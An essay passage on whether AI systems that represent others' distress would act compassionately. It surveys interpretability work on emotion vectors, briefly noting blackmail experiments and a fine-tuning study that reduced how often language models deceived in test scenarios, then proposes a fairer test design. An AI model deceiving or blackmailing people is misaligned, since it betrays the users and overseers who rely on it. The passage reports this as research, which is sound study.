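Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model represents the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's emotions with two almost unrelated sets of vectors. In the experiments on blackmail and on the model's preferences, they strengthened vectors that came from the stories. These vectors resemble the current speaker's set much more than the other speaker's. The experiments therefore show that representing an emotion as its own character's can affect what the model does, but they don't show whether representing the other speaker's distress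 has any such effect.

A language model's vectors for the other speaker's emotions seem to include something about how the present speaker would react, which hints that representing distress might produce concern. In one test, a user said he felt great after taking Tylenol. A "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, particularly just before the model replied. The model seems to have been preparing a worried answer to a user who was cheerful but in danger. To find out whether this representation produces concern, researchers would have to weaken it and see whether the model became less likely to help.

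### Building the link in

If representing another's distress doesn't reliably lead to help, engineers might try to create the link themselves. Yoshida and Man did this through the reward. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu and colleagues tried something closer to Hare's identification with the sufferer. They gave a language model pairs of prompts, one about itself and one about somebody else, and measured how much its internal activity differed between the two. They then adjusted the model to reduce that difference.

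The researchers trained three models this way, five times each, and tested every resulting version on 250 examples of a scenario that gave it an opportunity to deceive. The experiment measured how often the models deceived but not how they responded to anyone's suffering, and a model could stop lying to people and still not mind if they were in pain.

Overlap also might not produce compassion. A coupled Possessor feeds its Partner because it already has a drive to avoid hunger, and the coupling extends that drive to the Partner. If a language model has no aversion to any of its own states, making it represent others as it represents itself leaves no aversion to extend to them. It might end up equally indifferent to itself and to others.

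### What a fairer test would need

All these experiments test predictive representation, and a defender of the argument can say that none of the systems represented suffering experientially. A Possessor's "Low" is a single value in a program. Language models can describe agony in detail, but this doesn't show that they know what agony feels like. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings don't imply that the model feels anything. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argues that classifying situations and shaping what a model writes are only a small part of what emotions do in living things.

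A fairer test would need an agent with states we have good reason to regard as suffering. For example, the agent might give up rewards to escape these states and keep avoiding whatever had caused them. This behavior would not settle whether the agent felt anything, and if the agent did suffer, the researchers would have created that suffering in order to study it.

As with human observers, we would also need to check how well the agent understands its partner's state separately from whether it helped. We could test whether the agent can predict how much its partner would give up for relief, including in situations new to the agent. We could also test whether it represents its partner's distress with the same internal states it uses for its own.

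An agent used to test the argument should not already have been trained to help. This rules out ordinary chatbots, which learned from the writing of people who care about suffering and were further trained to be considerate. If such a model helped someone in pain, it might only be doing what it had learned to do. The agent should also be able to shut out another's distress as easily as relieve it, so that we could tell compassion from a wish to end its own discomfort.

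The best comparison would be with a second agent that predicted its partner equally well but had no such states of its own. If only the first agent helped, and kept helping when it could have shut out the distress, that would be some evidence for Pearce's view. A critic could reply that the first agent's designers had let the represented distress affect its goals. The designers could test this by blocking that effect while leaving the representation intact. If the agent then stopped helping, but predicted its partner as accurately as before and represented the distress in the same way, Pearce would have to say that blocking the effect had also stopped the agent from knowing what the distress was like.
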